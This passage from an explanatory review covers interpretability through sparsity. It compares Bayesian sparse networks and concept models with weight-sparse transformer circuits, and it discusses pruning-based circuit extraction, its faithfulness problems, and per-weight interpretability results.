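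A short list of reasons can also include wrong ones. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) studied image classifiers that first score named concepts, such as "black wing", and then use a few of them to choose a class. Some of these models learned an on/off variable for each concept in each image, using variational inference much as an LBBNN does for its weights. On a set of bird photographs, one model reached 83% accuracy with 16% of its concepts switched on, but only 15% of those concepts matched what human annotators had recorded in the image. Another reached 78% accuracy with 3% of its concepts on, and 54% of those matched.

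Panousis and Marcos then showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. People's average trust in a model closely followed a score that combines sparsity, accuracy and the share of correct concepts. Sparsity didn't improve the prediction of trust beyond this score, but the score already includes sparsity. The comparison also uses averages for each method, which usually correlate more strongly than individual judgments. Incorrect concepts are less of a problem for the inputs of LBBNNs, which are measured variables with known meanings, but the hidden nodes in these networks have no names.

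Høyheim and colleagues didn't test their drawings on people, so it is unknown whether researchers who see the mouse protein diagram understand the model better than those who see, for example, a ranked list of SHAP values.

### Built-in explanations or separate tools?

The main argument for building explanations into a model is that such explanations can't misrepresent it. Users of SHAP or LIME normally can't check how accurate an explanation is. Baer and colleagues note that different tools can disagree about the same prediction. Wong and colleagues cite research showing that explanations of single predictions can be easy to manipulate and can mislead people about the model as a whole. Høyheim and colleagues add that their approach avoids extra computation and carries uncertainty about the weights through to the explanation.

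The loss of accuracy may also be acceptable. *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead* (2023) compared methods for grading the ripeness of bananas and found that a decision tree was about 2.5% less accurate than the best black-box model. Of 20 people with a stake in the grading, 70% said they would give up about 5% of accuracy for a more transparent process. The survey was small and measured only stated preferences, and the loss would be harder to accept for the face photographs, where ISLaB was about 17 points behind the best model.

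One reply is that an explanation can be exact but of little use to the person who receives it. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) summarizes Zhou and Danks's view that interpretability depends on the audience as well as the model, because engineers, users and the people affected by a decision need different things from an explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly argue that people's behavior, not the model builder's preferences, should determine what counts as interpretable.

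Separate tools can also supply information that a graph leaves out. For example, shuffling an input's values among the test cases and measuring how far accuracy falls shows how much a sparse model depends on that input. Wong and colleagues combined a sparse layer with separate tools, using LIME and generated pictures to work out what the layer's features meant.

The best choice therefore depends on what someone needs to know. An auditor who wants to check that a lender's model can't directly use an applicant's age can rely on the absence of an active path, provided the lender makes its decisions with the sparse model. A loan officer who wants to catch the model's mistakes might get more help from a warning that an application is unusual.

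## Does this work for image networks and language models?

Active paths suit fully connected layers, where each weight joins one specific pair of nodes. Høyheim and colleagues also built versions of ISLaB with convolutional layers and on top of a vision transformer. These versions were more accurate on some photographs, but the researchers acknowledge that "the interpretability advantage is lost" in them. They leave open whether active paths can be extended to such layers.

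### Why active paths don't carry over

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and uses the same weights at every position. If pruning removes eight of the nine weights in a 3-by-3 filter, the filter is 89% sparse, but the remaining weight is still applied to almost every pixel as the filter moves across the image one pixel at a time. A list of the inputs with an active path would therefore include nearly the whole image. One could trace paths between filters instead, but what a filter represents isn't known in advance.

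Transformers raise a different problem. They split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and use attention to pass information between them. From each token $t$ the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and from the current token a query $q$. Attention then outputs

$$\sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot k_s)}$$

The shares $a_t$ act as the connections between tokens, but the model recalculates them for every text, and none is ever exactly zero. The trained weights only determine how the model computes the queries, keys and values, so no fixed drawing can show which tokens influence which.

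A token can still have an effect after pruning has removed every weight leading from it. Its key and value are then both zero, so it adds nothing to the weighted sum of values, but it still adds $\exp(0) = 1$ to the softmax denominator. If three other tokens also have a score of zero, its presence lowers each one's share of the attention from 1/3 to 1/4. In a fully connected network, by contrast, an input without an active path can't affect the prediction.

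People also rarely want pixels or words explained. A protein level means the same thing for every mouse, but a smile falls on different pixels if the face moves ten pixels to the left. Researchers therefore usually try to explain units inside the network.

### Do pruned image networks have clearer units?

Frankle and Bau found in 2019 that pruning an image classifier never increased the number of units that respond to recognizable concepts. Pruning also didn't shrink the share of nodes in the circuits of Zhang's vision transformer. Removing connections evidently doesn't guarantee that the remaining units will have clearer meanings.

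*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (Roy, Misra and Singh, 2026) reports a worse result, in which interpretability collapses at extreme sparsity. However, the study limited how many neurons could be active at once and did not prune weights. A network can have few active neurons for any one image and still connect every neuron to every other. Weight sparsity ensures that the interactions themselves are sparse, according to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

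Roy and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct computer-generated images of simple shapes. They attached a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's internal values using many neurons, only a few of which can be active at once. The autoencoder had 8,192 neurons, and the limit on active ones fell from 500 to 50 during training. They counted a neuron as dead if it was active in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and as specialized if it carried a lot of information about a single property, such as shape or color. The last column below gives the number of specialized neurons divided by the number still alive.

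| Images | Active neurons allowed | Dead | Specialized | Specialized, share of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (black and white) | 500 | 1.2% | 1,188 | 15% |
| dSprites | 50 | 34.4% | 328 or 1,188 | 6% or 22% |
| Shapes3D (color) | 500 | 4.8% | 905 | 12% |
| Shapes3D | 50 | 62.7% | 328 | 11% |

Some neurons count as dead because of how the term is defined. With 500 of 8,192 neurons active, the average neuron is active in 6.1% of cases. With 50 active, that drops to 0.6%, so many more neurons will fall below the 0.1% threshold even if nothing else changes. Dead neurons also aren't hard to interpret, because they do almost nothing.

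Losing specialized neurons would be more worrying, but on Shapes3D their share of the living neurons is about the same as before. We can't tell whether this holds on dSprites, because the paper gives two different counts for the same setting.

The neuron deaths themselves seem well established. With an L1 penalty instead of a fixed limit, 41.7% of neurons died on dSprites and 90.6% on Shapes3D, and another 100 passes through the data revived few or none. Reconstruction error stayed stable, so it didn't reveal the deaths. These results don't show the effect of removing weights, but they are relevant to methods that restrict both weights and activity. Gao and colleagues, who restrict both in their language models, found that a moderate limit on activity helped, while a strict one worsened the balance between ability and interpretability.

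### Training a language model with very few weights

Gao and colleagues used transformers similar to GPT-2, most of them with eight layers. Such a model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In most of their experiments, this list had 2,048 entries, or channels. Each attention or neuron layer reads from these channels and writes its results back. In a dense model, every neuron can read from and write to all the channels. If each neuron can use only a few, the model has less room to spread one concept over many channels.

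Training keeps only the largest weights after each step, and the number it keeps usually falls over the first half of training. Each update still covers all the weights, including those at zero, so a deleted weight can return if it becomes large enough. All matrices have the same share of nonzero weights, and the limit also applies to biases and the numbers that represent each token. Gao and colleagues usually keep at least four nonzero weights per neuron so that fewer neurons become permanently inactive, and they allow only one in four activations to be nonzero. The one dense part of the model is a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

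On a small language task, the hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues, even with some improvements, gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity than keeping the largest weights.

### Extracting a circuit for one task

A model with millions of nonzero weights is still too large to read, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part responsible for each of 20 simple tasks. Each task is a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=".

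They give every node an on/off mask. A node here is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. If node $i$ normally has the value $x_i$, its masked value is

$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ \bar{x}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau_i$ is a trainable number and $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average value over the training data. The same masks apply to every example and every token. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the masks to minimize

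$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

where $c$ sets the price of a node. The switch at zero has no useful slope, so the gradient calculation uses the slope of a sigmoid instead. Finally, a search finds the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

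This procedure tests whether the circuit is sufficient, since the model must do the task with everything else frozen at its average. To test whether the circuit is necessary, Gao and colleagues froze the circuit's nodes instead and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks became much worse, even though the circuits contain only a tiny fraction of the nodes.

They extracted circuits from dense models in the same way, and this comparison produced the 16-fold difference in circuit size.

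### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron as its value and copies that value to the last token, where it determines which mark closes the string.

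Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. In a simplified version, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates the two cases. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

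Gao and colleagues confirmed that the unpruned model makes this mistake. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These results are much better evidence than a sensible-looking diagram, because the circuit led the researchers to errors they might not have thought to look for.

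These are favorable examples, though. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for detailed study because their circuits looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed some leftover nodes by hand. The main parts of the string circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which the circuit uses, so someone might be able to find it without knowing the task in advance. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

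### Ability, readability and size

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. But with the same number of nonzero weights, a wider model predicted code better and had smaller circuits. In a wider model, there are more possible positions for those weights, and each neuron has fewer of them.

Longer training, by contrast, improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues also say it remains difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, because even specialized chips would need extra space to route scattered weights.

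Some nodes in the larger circuits still take part in several unrelated tasks. Others carry information in how strongly they activate, so knowing when they are active isn't enough to explain what they do. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has a different activation level for text outside a list, inside one list and inside two.

### Can pruning find a circuit that isn't there?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple English stories and repeated the main comparison. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third, which involved question marks, only some did, and by a smaller margin.

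Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. Given a phrase such as "when Rita" followed by an action, the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. One would not expect the original model to do this, but a circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time. For the sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", a circuit reached a similar loss with about 10 nodes. Choosing which nodes to freeze during pruning can therefore create a new behavior without changing any weights.

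The necessity test gives some protection against this, because removing a nonsense circuit can't destroy an ability that the full model never had. But a circuit for a real task can still reach the answer in a different way from the full model. In one of Drori's circuits for "he" and "she", an attention head gave equal attention to every token, while in the original model the same head attended mainly to the name. Pruning also changed the roles of some other nodes.

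The clearest failure came from sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the first person's gender, which is correct, or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Drori pruned the same model 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model gave it 0.81 on average. The circuits were small and accurate on the examples used to find them, but they used a shortcut that the full model didn't rely on.

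Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that the results are weak evidence about sparse training itself. Unlike the original study, Drori froze deleted nodes at zero instead of at their averages, because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. Using averages would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

Part of the problem may be a normalization step that rescales the signal just before the output. Pruning weakens the signal, so the rescaling amplifies the few nodes that remain. When Drori kept the original model's scaling, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this fix isn't enough.

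Gao and colleagues had already cautioned that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other texts, instead of with its average. If the node really is irrelevant, performance should hardly change.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without first choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero and find the places in a large text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short Python function. For one weight in the Python model, the best rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

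To score a rule, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the rule applies. Suppose removing the weight raises the average loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces this increase to 0.0001. The rule has then recovered 90% of the effect. They also restore the weight only where the rule does not apply. If the increase is then 0.00095, those places account for just 5% of the effect. The score is

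$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse}) = \min(0.90,\ 0.95) = 0.90$$

where the inverse is that 5%. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version requires the score to hold up reliably over ten new samples of text:

| Model | Interpretable on the original text | Interpretable on new text, strict test |
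|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights in the neuron layers. The two Drori models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. The four models ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points.

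The dense model may still contain more interpretable weights in total. Out of 10,000 possible weights, Drori's sparse model keeps about 200, and roughly 19 of those would pass the strict test. The dense model keeps all 10,000, and about 150 would pass. But the sparse model has only about 181 unexplained weights, compared with about 9,850 in the dense model, and this is a large advantage for anyone trying to understand the whole model.

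The rules show when a weight matters but don't explain what it does. They also cover only simple patterns in nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to meaning or to much earlier text would fail the test even if a person could explain it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their percentages as a lower bound.

### What about ordinary dense models?

Since people mostly use dense models, Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one with "bridges". Before each attention or neuron layer, one small map translates the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training adjusts the sparse model and the bridges so that switching between the models partway through gives nearly the same predictions as the dense model alone.

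In a test with four-layer models, Gao and colleagues found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. After a bridge translated this change to the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change for a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

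Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, don't train a separate sparse model. They replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$. Between them is a new layer of units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For example, if ten inputs all connect to ten outputs with equal weights, a single unit in the middle can replace those 100 connections with 20. The method looks for the factors that minimize

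$$\mathbb{E}_h \left\| hW - hAB \right\|^2$$

with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$. Here $h$ is a set of values that the matrix receives when the model processes ordinary text, so the approximation is best for inputs that actually occur.

Yan and colleagues then rank the new units by their estimated effect on a task and keep the highest-ranked ones. They test sufficiency and necessity much as Gao and colleagues do, on examples not used for the ranking. They report that in GPT-2 and Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits typically needed fewer connections than those of competing methods to reach the same scores. Fitting the factors took less than 1% of the data those methods needed to match the original model equally well. The factors have to be sparse, because even an exact factorization would connect each unit to nearly everything if its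 factors were dense.

Ranking the units individually may make the kind of shortcut Drori found less likely, since no training step searches for the combination of units that gives the right answers. But the circuit is part of the product $AB$, which only approximates $W$. Yan and colleagues replaced just one matrix in most experiments. When they replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices in GPT-2, the small errors added up, and they had to train the nonzero values further to correct for this.

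Changing the model may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the ordinary neurons of language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and trace circuits directly through these neurons.

### How this differs from Bayesian selection

In a summary of their work, Gao and colleagues call their circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent", meaning that one circuit covers every example of a task. But each circuit covers only its own task, so even a perfect set of 20 would explain only 20 narrow choices. A node missing from the string circuit may be essential for counting brackets, whereas an ISLaB drawing shows every input that the sparse model uses in any prediction.

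These models also lack inclusion probabilities. The researchers decide in advance how many weights to keep, and as with other magnitude pruning, you can't tell from the finished model which weights were close to the cutoff. The masks that define a circuit are likewise either on or off.

One could prune the same model many times, as Drori did, and count how often each node appears. A node that appears in 70 of 77 circuits would be a safer part of an explanation than one in only 5. But this frequency would measure how consistently the pruning method selects the node in one trained model, not how strongly the data support it.
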